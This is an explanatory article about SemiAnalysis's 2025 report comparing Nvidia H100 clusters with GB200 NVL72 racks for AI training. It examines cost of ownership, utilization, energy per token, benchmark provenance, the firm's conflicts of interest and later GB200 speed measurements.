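# SemiAnalysis's 2025 comparison of H100 clusters and GB200 NVL72 racks

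## The report and the two systems it compares

On 20 August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball. It compares two generations of Nvidia hardware for training large AI models. The older is the H100 server, which has eight H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). Companies network hundreds or thousands of these servers into a cluster. The newer is the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs that runs as a single system. Patel and Nishball asked whether the rack trained models more cheaply than the servers after accounting for price, power and breakdowns.

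In August 2025, SemiAnalysis was cautious about the GB200 NVL72. Each GPU in the rack cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it had to work at least 1.6 times as fast to pay off, and nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the new racks. SemiAnalysis expected significant efficiency gains by the end of 2025 as the software matured. Nvidia has since published results for a training benchmark on 8,192 GB200 GPUs working together.

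Nvidia's marketing had promised much more than 1.6. Its product page advertises training four times as fast as on the H100, though the small print describes this as a projection for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on nearly 33,000 GPUs of either kind. Patel and Nishball had doubted such multiples since Nvidia announced Blackwell, the chip generation inside the GB200. They pointed out in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (2024) that the H100 had been a poor improvement per dollar on its predecessor, the A100, because the price had risen so much.

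### Eight GPUs against 72

A large model needs far more memory and computing power than one GPU can supply, so engineers split the work over many GPUs. These exchange partial results throughout the run, at a speed that depends on where the GPUs are. In an H100 server, eight GPUs and four switch chips share a circuit board. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction from each GPU. Data bound for another server travels over a slower network, which is InfiniBand in the cluster behind the H100 benchmarks. Each server there has eight InfiniBand links of 400 gigabits per second, which gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second, a ninth of the NVLink speed.

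An NVLink domain is the group of GPUs that NVLink connects directly. An H100 server's domain has eight GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 rack's has 72. According to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the rack has nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, each compute tray with four GPUs and two of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. The trays plug into a copper backplane of cable cartridges at the rear, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch.

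Patel, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, counted 5,184 copper cables in that backplane. Each GPU sends 900 gigabytes (7,200 gigabits) per second and receives the same amount. One cable carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, so each of the 72 GPUs needs 72 cables, 36 to send and 36 to receive. Optical links would have required 648 transceivers per rack, which they estimated would have drawn about 19 kilowatts and cost Nvidia about $550,000 before markup. They also rated the newest optical parts as much less reliable than copper. A year later, however, Patel and Nishball singled out the copper backplane as not reliable enough.

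Packing 72 GPUs this close together concentrates the heat. Air-cooled H100 racks typically support about 40 kilowatts, and a GB200 NVL72 needs about 120, so it uses liquid to cool its GPUs and CPUs and air to cool the other parts. Few data centers could handle that in 2024, and Patel and colleagues expected at the time that most buyers would choose a version that split the 72 GPUs between two racks of 66 kilowatts each. The figures below come from their article, the 2025 comparison, Nvidia, and SemiAnalysis's specification page *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*.

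| | H100 server | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one NVLink domain | 8 | 72 |
| NVLink speed per GPU, each way | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Cooling | air | liquid for GPUs and CPUs, air for the rest |
| Typical power per rack | about 40 kW | about 120 kW |
| Rated power per GPU chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 2,500 |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 5,000 |

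The benefit of a larger domain depends on the model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3 405B, one of the models in the H100 benchmarks, is dense, so it uses all 405 billion for each token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Many of its layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router picks four, each token uses a sixteenth of that layer's expert parameters.

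Engineers usually place the experts on different GPUs. At each mixture-of-experts layer, a token's data must then travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results must travel back. If the experts occupy 64 GPUs, they span eight H100 servers, and if the router picks evenly, seven of every eight transfers leave the server and drop to network speed. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, all 64 GPUs fit inside one NVLink domain, so every transfer stays within it. Dense models have less to gain from the rack because engineers can often keep their heaviest exchanges within eight GPUs.

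This reasoning is sound, but SemiAnalysis uses it to explain the rack's lead in serving MoE models to users, which differs from training them. Training software can overlap some of the traffic with computation, so a ninefold larger domain does not produce a fixed speed-up. Patel and Nishball expected part of the gain to depend on labs designing their models around the larger domain, which had not yet happened.

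### How to measure a training system

A chip's peak arithmetic rate is a poor guide to its training speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into the model's own calculations. The instructions for one of the H100 benchmarks, Nvidia's *NeMo GPT3 175B Pretrain 25.04 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), include a worked example with GPT-3 175B, a dense model from 2020. Training on one sequence of 2,048 tokens takes about 2.2 quadrillion operations. If 128 H100s process 256 sequences in 5.9 seconds, each GPU performs about 746 trillion useful operations per second. Dividing this by the peak rate of 1,979 trillion gives an MFU of 37.7%.

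That example uses the FP8 peak. BF16 and FP8 are formats for storing numbers, in 16 bits and 8 bits. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen. Computing in the coarser format is faster, and an H100's peak rate in FP8 is twice its peak in BF16. But FP8 covers a narrower range of numbers, which can make training unstable, and Nvidia's guide to its benchmarking tools recommends using it only for the operations that tolerate it. An MFU figure can therefore be interpreted only if its format is known. For example, an H100 at 40% MFU in FP8 does about 790 trillion useful operations per second, while one at 54% in BF16 does about 530 trillion.

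Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the purchase cost spread over the system's life plus the running costs, here given per GPU-hour. In an invented example, one GPU's share of the hardware costs $35,000 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, so the hardware costs about 80 cents an hour. If power, space and interest add 50 cents, the TCO is $1.30 per GPU-hour.

Performance per TCO is training throughput divided by total cost of ownership. A GB200 GPU that trained a model twice as fast as an H100, at 1.6 times the hourly cost, would deliver 1.25 times as much training per dollar. If it were only 1.4 times as fast, it would deliver about 12% less per dollar than the H100. Breakdowns reduce performance per TCO because a GPU that sits idle for a tenth of its paid hours loses a tenth of its throughput but costs nearly the same.

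### SemiAnalysis and its customers

Patel founded SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. By April 2026 it had 85 employees and more than 250,000 newsletter subscribers, most of them on the free tier and a minority paying $500 a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026). Subscriptions bring in only a fraction of its revenue, most of which comes from selling research and data to start-ups, investment firms and big technology companies. SemiAnalysis also does consulting and technical due diligence for investors.

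Two SemiAnalysis products are directly relevant to the 2025 comparison. The *AI Cloud TCO Model* is a workbook that calculates a GPU's hourly cost from the costs of servers, networking, data-center space, power and capital. Cloud operators use it to decide which chips to buy, and lenders use it to assess loans secured by GPUs. ClusterMAX is a set of ratings for companies that rent out GPUs, which SemiAnalysis first issued in March 2025.

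SemiAnalysis has conflicts of interest, and they are fairly open. The companies it covers are often its paying clients, including Nvidia, according to Wallstreetcn. Patel holds stakes in about 20 start-ups, including Prime Intellect, which ClusterMAX rated Bronze, a rating Patel cites as proof of fairness. SemiAnalysis also takes paid commissions, including a cost comparison of GPU clouds for the cloud provider Nebius. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* advertises that Nebius was cheapest in all three scenarios. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* requires staff to get approval for every personal trade and restricts their trading in chip and AI shares. A licensed supervisory analyst reviews the research for institutional investors before it is published, but not the newsletter, where the GB200 comparison appeared.

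None of this seems to have made the firm soft on Nvidia. According to The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026), Patel says Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events after he published some of what it was about to announce. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised SemiAnalysis on stage, and days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next chips. The August 2025 comparison is also critical of a client's flagship product. But critical scoops attract subscribers, so the firm may still have a stake in the story even if it is independent of Nvidia.

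### Where the evidence came from

The H100 performance figures are Nvidia's own. Patel and Nishball write of "our benchmark runs", but they say the runs used scripts from Nvidia's DGX Cloud benchmarking team on EOS, Nvidia's internal H100 cluster. Their figures match Nvidia's published ones. For GPT-3 175B on 128 H100s with late-2024 software, Patel and Nishball report an MFU of 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8, and Nvidia lists 53.54% and 39.52%.

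The figures are easy to check because Nvidia shares the scripts and settings. They are also close to a best case, because Nvidia's engineers tuned the machines and Nvidia's training software, NeMo Megatron-LM, gets new speed-ups before plain PyTorch, which many developers prefer. Customers' clusters can fall well short of these figures. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that an older H100 service from Google Cloud delivered 10% lower MFU than the market average on a model of about 70 billion parameters, and 15–20% lower on a mid-sized MoE model.

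Nvidia has an interest in the results for both systems, but an optimistic H100 figure works against the newer GB200 by raising the speed it has to beat. Any bias in the GB200's favor would have to come from the GB200 measurements.

Nvidia uses the same benchmark recipes to award cloud providers its "Exemplar Cloud" label. Patel and Nishball announced that the label would count heavily in the next version of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's own rating system. In the same article, they thanked the Nvidia team for the reference numbers.

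The GPT-3 benchmark can establish how fast a healthy cluster runs, but it also provides almost no evidence of how often one fails, because the test is so short. It stops after 50 training steps, about half an hour in Nvidia's sample log, and takes its speed from the last step. Nvidia estimates that training on a trillion tokens in FP8 would take 124 days on the same 128 GPUs.

The costs come from SemiAnalysis's own model. The firm has good access to prices because clients of its *Accelerator Industry Model* include hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and major chipmakers. Investors who lend against GPUs also have reason to complain if the estimates are bad. But the workbook is a separate product, which even paying newsletter subscribers do not receive. An outsider can check the purchase prices against other reports, but has to take more of the hourly cost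 on trust. The ratio between the two systems' hourly costs has been stable. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* used $1.86 an hour for a GB200 GPU and $1.17 for an H100, which is again a ratio of 1.6, but these figures come from the same model and are not independent confirmation.

The reliability claims are the least well supported. They come from unnamed rack operators who, in the public text, complain about the backplane and the tools for diagnosing its faults. Anonymity is normal here because a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for supply is unlikely to criticise it openly, and SemiAnalysis is well placed to hear such complaints. They are decent evidence that a problem existed, but poor evidence of its size, since the public text gives no failure rate or count of affected racks. An operator with faulty racks may also want to put pressure on its supplier.

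Part of the report is behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription learn that the GB200 had to be 1.6 times as fast as the H100, but not how fast it was. The public part contains the cost comparison, three recommendations to Nvidia, and H100 benchmarks for GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 3, with cost and energy per token for most of them. The paywalled part contains the GB200 benchmarks on two MoE models (Llama 4 400B and DeepSeek 670B), the detailed analysis of downtime, and the performance per TCO adjusted for downtime.

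## Benchmark runs on H100 clusters: throughput, cost and energy per token

With software from December 2024, each H100 in Nvidia's cluster trained GPT-3 175B in FP8 at about 728 tokens per second, costing 54.2 cents per million tokens. A GB200 GPU costs 1.6 times as much per hour, so it would have to process about 1,165 tokens per second on the same model to match the H100's cost per token.

The table gives the main H100 results from Patel and Nishball. The cost and energy entries for Llama 3 70B are calculated from ratios and household figures in their text.

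| Model | H100s | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 | Cost per million tokens | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, January 2024 software | 128 | 34% | 29.5% | $0.72 (FP8) | – |
| GPT-3 175B, December 2024 software | 128 | 54% | 39.5% | $0.54 (FP8) | 2.46 J (FP8), 3.63 J (BF16) |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% | – | 1.14 J (FP8) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% | $0.36 (BF16) | 1.22 J (FP8) |
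| Llama 3 405B | 2,304 | 54% | 43% | $1.95 (BF16) | 8.8 J (BF16) |

### GPT-3 175B on 128 GPUs

GPT-3 175B does not fit in the memory of one server, so each copy of the model, or replica, is spread over 32 GPUs. The 128 GPUs hold four replicas, which train on different text and combine their results before each update. Pipeline parallelism divides each replica's 96 layers among eight groups of four GPUs, which work like stations on an assembly line. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer among the four GPUs in a group. These four GPUs exchange partial results several times per layer, so they need the NVLink connections inside a server.

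Patel and Nishball explain why splitting each layer of GPT-3 across four GPUs is better than splitting it across all eight in a server. GPT-3 represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. A four-way split gives each GPU slices 3,072 numbers wide, compared with 1,536 for an eight-way split. With wider slices, a GPU does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory and spends less time waiting.

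Each training step covers 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 524,000 tokens. Nvidia's *NeMo GPT3 175B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025) lists 8.3 seconds per step in BF16 and 5.6 seconds in FP8. FP8 is about 48% faster, even though its MFU, measured against a peak twice as high, is lower.

FP8 has the lower MFU because it doubles peak arithmetic speed but does not speed up everything else as much. Some operations stay in 16 bits, and GPUs still have to wait for each other. The step times fit a rough model in which FP8 halves 5.4 of the 8.3 seconds and leaves the other 2.9 unchanged, so the unaccelerated work takes up a larger share of each step.

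The cost figures can be reproduced from Nvidia's throughput figures. Patel and Nishball assume that an H100 costs $1.42 an hour, before any rental margin. At 54.2 cents per million tokens, that pays for 2.62 million tokens an hour, or 728 per second. Nvidia lists 93,190 tokens per second for 128 GPUs, which is also 728 each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each GPU performs about 764 trillion useful operations per second, or 38.6% of the FP8 peak. Nvidia's figure of 39.5% is slightly higher mainly because it includes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which the six-operation estimate omits.

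### Software gains during 2024

In January 2024, the same benchmark ran at 34% MFU in BF16 and 29.5% in FP8. By December, Nvidia's software had raised throughput on the same chips by 57% in BF16 and 34% in FP8. Patel and Nishball credit engineers who merged more operations into single GPU programs and others who reduced the share of each chip used for communication. The FP8 cost fell from 72 to 54.2 cents per million tokens. At those rates, the cost of processing the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's original training run would fall from $218,000 to $162,000.

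Nvidia claims a smaller gain for 2024, 25% from its NeMo software, probably because it used different models or a different starting point. Its own GPT-3 baselines do show late progress, since the BF16 MFU it listed for NeMo 24.11, 49.9%, is about 7% below the later figure of 53.5%. The gains may have slowed after that, as Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025 on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model.

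Because of these gains, the GB200 had to beat an H100 that was much faster than it had been a year earlier. The H100 had also been in mass deployment for about two years by December 2024, so a test of the GB200 in its first months compares immature GB200 software with mature H100 software. A poor early result for the GB200 would be weak evidence about its eventual speed.

### Larger models and clusters

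In the scaling runs, the batch (the number of sequences per step) grew in proportion to the cluster, so each GPU kept the same amount of work. This is weak scaling. It is easier than strong scaling, in which more GPUs share a fixed batch and each does less work between data exchanges.

Llama 3 405B scaled well. Each replica occupied 144 GPUs, and the larger clusters ran more replicas. According to Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), BF16 MFU fell only from 54.9% on 576 GPUs to 54.2% on 2,304, and FP8 MFU from 43.6% to 42.8%. Patel and Nishball put the cost of training on the largest cluster at $1.95 per million tokens in BF16, or $29.1 million for 15 trillion tokens. At the same hourly cost, Nvidia's FP8 throughput implies about $1.23 per million tokens, or $18.5 million in total.

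The $29.1 million figure is probably too low for a real run. At the benchmark's BF16 speed, 2,304 H100s would need just over a year to process 15 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,000 H100s and, according to Patel and Nishball, reached a BF16 MFU of 41%. This fell to 38% in a later phase with sequences of 131,072 tokens, which Meta had to split across 16 servers. At 41% MFU and the same hourly cost, the run would cost about $38 million.

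Part of the gap may come from batch size. The 2,304-GPU run processed about 8 million tokens per step. With the same work per GPU, 16,000 GPUs would process about 57 million tokens per step, and a model tends to learn less from each token when the batch is very large. A lab would therefore give each replica less work per step, which lowers efficiency.

Llama 3 70B lost more efficiency in FP8 than in BF16 as the cluster grew. In FP8, its MFU fell from 38.1% on 64 GPUs to 35.5% on 2,048. Patel and Nishball call this a 10% drop, but their figures give about 7%, and their energy estimate also rises by 7%. The BF16 loss was only about 1.5%. They found the FP8 drop surprising because the work per replica had not changed. A likely reason is that faster arithmetic leaves less time to hide the communication between replicas. GPT-3 shows a similar pattern in Nvidia's baselines, losing about 6% in FP8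 and 2% in BF16 between 128 and 2,048 GPUs.

Nvidia has advertised better scaling than this for Llama 3 70B. It says the time to train on a trillion tokens falls from 115.4 days to 3.8, for only 2.6% more cost. Even a 7% penalty is small for a run that finishes about 30 times sooner.

### Energy per token

Patel and Nishball estimated the energy use rather than metering it. They added up the power of the cluster's GPUs, CPUs, networking, storage and other parts, then increased the total to cover cooling and other overhead at a typical colocation data center (one that rents space to several companies). Dividing that power by the training speed gave 2.46 joules per token for GPT-3 in FP8, 3.63 for GPT-3 in BF16, and 8.8 for Llama 3 405B in BF16.

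At 728 tokens per second, 2.46 joules per token amounts to about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including data-center overhead. The other two results also work out to about 1.8 kilowatts, so Patel and Nishball seem to have used one power figure throughout. If so, energy per token differs only because throughput does, and FP8 uses a third less in these estimates because it is faster. Real power draw varies with the workload, so the measured saving might be different.

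The figure of 1.8 kilowatts is at least plausible. In *100,000 H100 Clusters* (2024), Patel and Nishball estimated 700 watts for the GPU, 575 for its share of the rest of the server, and about 10% more for the rest of the cluster. That makes 1.4 kilowatts before cooling, so 1.8 kilowatts implies an overhead of about 28%.

Patel and Nishball compare the totals with the 10,791 kilowatt-hours that an average US household used in 2022. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in FP8 would take the energy that 19 households use in a year, or 28 households in BF16. Training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens would take the energy that 3,400 households use in a year. Most of the difference comes from the amount of training data, since Llama 3 405B is 2.3 times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on 50 times as many tokens.

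### From benchmark to training run

The dollar and household figures each cover one successful run and leave out failed runs, earlier experiments, and researchers' pay. Patel and Nishball stress these omissions and attribute the growth in AI's energy use to the many experiments and failed attempts.

The runs are also too small to show how the H100 performs at frontier scale. By June 2024 several labs were building clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, over 40 times as many as in the largest benchmark run. Patel and Nishball reported at the time that labs were reaching at most 35% MFU in FP8 and 40% in 16-bit formats on trillion-parameter models. Those figures are close to Meta's 41% and well below the benchmark's 54%.

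A 50-step test misses most failures and cannot show whether FP8 training stays stable for months. The Llama 3 405B benchmark also uses synthetic data, so it does not test how well a cluster feeds real text to its GPUs.

Ordinary clusters tend to be slower than Nvidia's reference system even when nothing breaks. Nvidia routinely finds that its partners' clusters fall 8–12% short with identical hardware. In one case, an H100 cluster trained Llama 3 70B 12% slower than the reference, a shortfall that a buyer budgeting from the reference figures would have missed. A power setting limited the cluster's CPUs to 3.0 gigahertz instead of 3.8, and background tasks competed with the training software for CPU cores. Engineers cut the gap to 3% by fixing these and related settings.

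The biggest gap in the public results is mixture-of-experts models, which should benefit most from the GB200's larger NVLink domain. Nvidia has since published H100 figures for one such model, DeepSeek V3, using PyTorch-based software. *Accelerating Large-Scale Mixture-of-Experts Training in PyTorch* reports 250 trillion useful operations per second per GPU on 256 H100s, and *NeMo AutoModel Performance Summary* reports 216 trillion on 1,024. In BF16, those are MFUs of about 25% and 22%, less than half of what the dense models achieved. The model and the software both differ from the earlier runs, so the figures do not show how much each contributed to the drop.

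The model is still far cheaper to train than Llama 3 405B because each token uses only a small part of it. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, each GPU processed 865 tokens per second. At $1.42 per GPU-hour, training costs about 46 cents per million tokens, so 15 trillion tokens would cost about $6.8 million.

### Requests for wider benchmarks

Patel and Nishball asked Nvidia to benchmark the hyperscalers and its smaller cloud partners and to publish the results. Customers could then compare providers before signing contracts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and demand a discount from slow ones. They also wanted Nvidia to run benchmarks in native PyTorch and to bring new speed-ups to PyTorch within a month of their release in NeMo. In their view, Nvidia's engineers should work on TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, instead of NeMo.

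Nvidia has done much of what they asked on PyTorch. It published the first of the DeepSeek V3 results above in November 2025, three months after the request. By April 2026 the tests for its Exemplar Cloud label included a TorchTitan version of DeepSeek V3 (Salivio, 2026, *Vultr named NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud after Blackwell tests*). In July 2026 Nvidia said it had contributed to TorchTitan and to JAX, another training framework, so that both would run at full speed on its newer GB300 racks. Nvidia's *Performance Summary* also lists training speeds per GPU for the H100, GB200 and other systems, by software release.

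There has been less progress on comparing cloud providers. Nvidia announced in 2026 that six cloud partners had earned the Exemplar label: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Vultr and YTL. Oracle has passed too. According to its *OCI Achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud Validation*, a provider must come within 5% of Nvidia's target results. Nvidia describes the program as "making performance results public", but does not appear to have published scores for each provider.

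CoreWeave reports that, using 512 GPUs in its GB200 clusters, it beat Nvidia's reference MFU by 1.9–4.7% on four models. Lambda reports only that its H100s came within 5% of the reference. Providers with bad results have little reason to publish them, and Nvidia does not name the partners whose clusters fell 8–12% short. Customers can therefore find out which providers passed, but they can't tell how large a discount to demand from one that didn't.

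## The cost model and the speed of GB200 training

In Nvidia's tests, a GB200 GPU trains large language models 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an H100. It costs 1.6 times as much per hour, so it provides roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as much training per dollar, before accounting for breakdowns.

### From purchase price to cost per hour

According to Patel and Nishball, an H100 server cost about $190,000 in August 2025. Storage, networking and other items brought the total to $250,000 for a typical hyperscaler, or $31,250 for each of the server's eight GPUs. A GB200 NVL72 rack cost $3.1 million by itself and $3.9 million with the same extras, or about $54,200 for each of its 72 GPUs. The GB200 cost about 1.7 times as much per GPU. The ratio was between 1.6 and 1.7 for smaller buyers.

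The rack price is close to $3 million, which Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* describes as the most-quoted figure. The sources quoting it may all rely on the same few estimates.

Some coverage compared a full GB200 rack with a single H100 server. *Morgan Stanley* (Saleem, 2025), an article on the technology site Wccftech, compared the $3.1 million rack with "around $190,000 for an H100 rack", which makes the GB200 look 16 times as expensive. But $190,000 buys one server with eight GPUs. Nine of those servers, enough to match the GB200 rack's 72 GPUs, would cost $1.7 million.

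Running costs differ less than purchase prices. SemiAnalysis puts the all-in power of a GB200 GPU at 1.87 kilowatts, including its share of CPUs, network cards and cooling. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kilowatts for an H100, so a GB200 uses 1.37 times as much power per GPU. The equipment around each chip uses about the same power in both systems, so the 500-watt difference comes from the chips themselves, which use up to 1,200 watts in a GB200 and up to 700 in an H100.

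The public half of the 2025 comparison doesn't show how purchase and running costs combine into the TCO ratio of 1.6, but plausible assumptions reproduce it. If a buyer pays for the hardware with a five-year loan at 9% interest, repayments on the H100 come to about 89 cents an hour, which leaves 53 cents of SemiAnalysis's $1.42 for running costs. Repayments on the GB200 come to $1.54. If running costs rise in proportion to power, they add 73 cents, for a total of $2.27, or 1.6 times the H100's cost.

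The terms of the loan don't affect the result much, because on these assumptions the ratio has to fall between 1.37 (the ratio for power) and 1.73 (the ratio for purchase price).

| Per GPU | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server or rack alone | $23,750 | $43,100 | 1.8 |
| With networking, storage and other items | $31,250 | $54,200 | 1.7 |
| All-in power | 1.37 kW | 1.87 kW | 1.4 |
| Hourly TCO, August 2025 | $1.42 | about $2.27 | 1.6 |
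| Hourly TCO, July 2026 | $1.17 | $1.86 | 1.6 |

SemiAnalysis's July 2026 costs are about 18% lower than its 2025 costs for both systems, but part of the difference may come from comparing different kinds of buyers. The July figures are for large hyperscalers, and SemiAnalysis gives $1.55 for an H100 at a smaller cloud company. Patel and Nishball don't say which kind of buyer their $1.42 is for.

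The 1.6 break-even is for a company choosing between two new systems. A company that already owns H100s has paid for them, so it would compare the GB200's full cost with the H100's running costs alone. In the loan example, that is $2.27 against 53 cents, and the GB200 would have to be more than four times as fast to justify replacing a working H100. (This ignores the H100's resale value, and any shortage of power or space that would make old hardware expensive to keep.)

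Customers who pay retail prices also need a larger speedup to justify the GB200. SemiAnalysis lists retail rates of $4.00 an hour for a GB200 GPU and $1.78 for an H100, so the GB200 must be 2.25 times as fast to match the H100's cost for the same work.

### Measured training speed

MLPerf Training 5.0, a round of industry benchmarks released in June 2025, provided the first public measurements to compare with Nvidia's projected fourfold speed-up. The benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Vendors tune their own entries, so the results are close to a best case.

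Nvidia advertised "up to 2.6x" the performance of Hopper per GPU in that round. The 2.6x figure came from Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, on eight GPUs. The time for the Llama 3.1 405B pretraining benchmark on 512 GPUs fell from 269 minutes to 121, a 2.2x speed-up.

The Llama figure is the most relevant and the fairest. For the smaller models, Nvidia compared its new GB200 entries with H100 entries that used earlier software, so some of the gain may come from the software. Those tests also used only eight GPUs, too few to benefit from the larger NVLink domain. Both Llama times come from the 2025 round, but Nvidia labels the older chips only "Hopper", which could mean the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

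Nvidia compared the two GPUs in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper about its software library for training large models. When training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, each GB200 GPU processed 4,020 tokens per second, 2.85 times the H100's 1,412. At the 2025 hourly costs, training would cost about 16 cents per million tokens on the GB200 and 28 cents on the H100.

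| Model and test | GPUs | Precision | Speed-up | Training per dollar, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2, MLPerf 5.0 | 8 of each | – | 2.64 | 1.65 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, MLPerf 5.0 | 8 of each | – | 2.51 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf 5.0 | 512 of each | – | 2.22 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-235B, Megatron Core | 256 of each | BF16 | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Megatron Core | 256 GB200, 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 2.85 | 1.78 |

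The DeepSeek-V3 runs differed in cluster size and in the version of FP8 they used. The H100 cluster was four times as large, which usually reduces efficiency somewhat. This probably explains little of the gap, because Nvidia found that its newer GB300 racks kept 98.5% of their speed per GPU when scaled from 256 GPUs to 1,024. H100s depend more on the slower network, though, and could lose more. Of the two FP8 versions, only the GB200's has direct support in its chip's arithmetic units.

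Qwen3-235B, another MoE model, gives a cleaner comparison, with 256 GPUs and BF16 on both sides. The speed-up there was 2.4.

In all of these MoE tests, Nvidia forced the router to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert. Real routers distribute tokens less evenly, so GPUs with less popular experts wait for the busy ones. The absolute speeds are therefore higher than real training would reach on either system, and it's hard to say which one uneven routing would slow more.

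### Why the GB200 is faster

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each MoE layer, and Nvidia spread them over groups of 64 GPUs, four experts to a GPU. On H100s, where each group spans eight servers, moving tokens between servers would take nearly half of each training step with standard software. Nvidia's engineers reduced this time with a faster communication library and ran much of the remaining communication at the same time as computation. This overlap needs extra memory, which is scarce on an H100, so the H100s discarded more intermediate results and recalculated them later.

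On the GB200, the traffic stays within the rack, so the engineers didn't need to overlap it with computation. Each GPU also has 192 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so they could divide the model into four pipeline stages instead of eight and recalculate less. The CPUs then became the bottleneck because they could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

Most of the speed-up still comes from faster arithmetic. A GB200 GPU's peak rate is about 2.5 times an H100's in either format, so at equal MFU it would train 2.5 times as fast. On DeepSeek-V3 its MFU was 21%, against 19% for the H100. The larger NVLink domain and memory thus kept utilization about the same on a much faster chip, which is useful but adds little speed beyond the faster arithmetic. To reach Nvidia's fourfold claim at the same precision, the GB200 would need about 1.6 times the H100's MFU.

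Nvidia did report more than four times Hopper's speed on Llama 3.1 405B in the next MLPerf round, 5.1, in November 2025. But it used the GB300 NVL72, a later rack with faster chips, so the result doesn't support the claim for the GB200.

### Gains from software

Nvidia's undated "earlier" GB200 result for DeepSeek-V3 was 606 trillion operations per second per GPU. The Megatron Core result of March 2026 was 1,048 trillion, 73% more. Software probably accounts for most of the increase, though the precision or other settings may also have changed.

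In July 2026 Nvidia advertised the GB300 by comparing a new record of 1,648 trillion with the old GB200 figure of 606 trillion. It called this about three times the throughput "in a single generation". The new record is 1.6 times the March GB200 figure, which agrees with the "up to 1.6x" that Nvidia reported when both racks ran the same MLPerf tests in 2026.

Many of the improvements are small. For its June 2026 DeepSeek-V3 entry in MLPerf Training 6.0, Nvidia lists gains of about 8% from merging GPU operations and recording a whole training step in advance, so that the CPU no longer has to launch each operation. It attributes another 8% to better overlap of communication with computation, 5% to faster routing, and 4% to more even pipeline stages. Together, these gains compound to 27%, the same as the increase in the GB300's DeepSeek-V3 speed over three months.

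DeepSeek-V3 was new to MLPerf in that round. Nvidia trained it on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, according to the company's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, but published no Hopper result for comparison. Llama 3.1 405B is a better measure of progress. Microsoft Azure trained it to the required quality in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, or about 58,000 GPU-minutes. Nvidia's 512-GPU entry a year earlier used 62,000. If the quality target was the same, the GB200 had become efficient enough to offset the usual losses from a cluster 16 times as large. Lower precision may have helped, since Nvidia used a 4-bit format for some of its 2026 entries.

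Evidence from customers is more limited. Nvidia reports that the AI company Cohere's training for its North product ran three times as fast on the GB200, but doesn't describe the system the GB200 replaced. The figure is at least consistent with the benchmarks.

### The results behind the paywall

UncoverAlpha's *AI compute*, an investor newsletter, reports second-hand that SemiAnalysis found the GB200's performance per TCO had not overtaken the H100's by May 2025 but was 1.5 times as high by July. SemiAnalysis expected it to reach 2.7 times by the end of the year.

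UncoverAlpha may have confused performance per TCO with speed. It describes 1.5 as "close to the target range", but the only target it mentions is the speed-up of 1.6 to 1.7 needed to break even. A performance per TCO of 1.5 would already be far above break-even. The public half of the comparison contains none of these figures, so readers can't use it to check whether UncoverAlpha made this mistake.

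The two readings lead to very different conclusions:

| | If the figures are performance per TCO | If the figures are speed-ups |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.4 times as fast, 1.5 times the training per dollar | 1.5 times as fast, 0.94 times the training per dollar |
| Forecast for end of 2025 | 4.3 times as fast, 2.7 times the training per dollar | 2.7 times as fast, 1.7 times the training per dollar |

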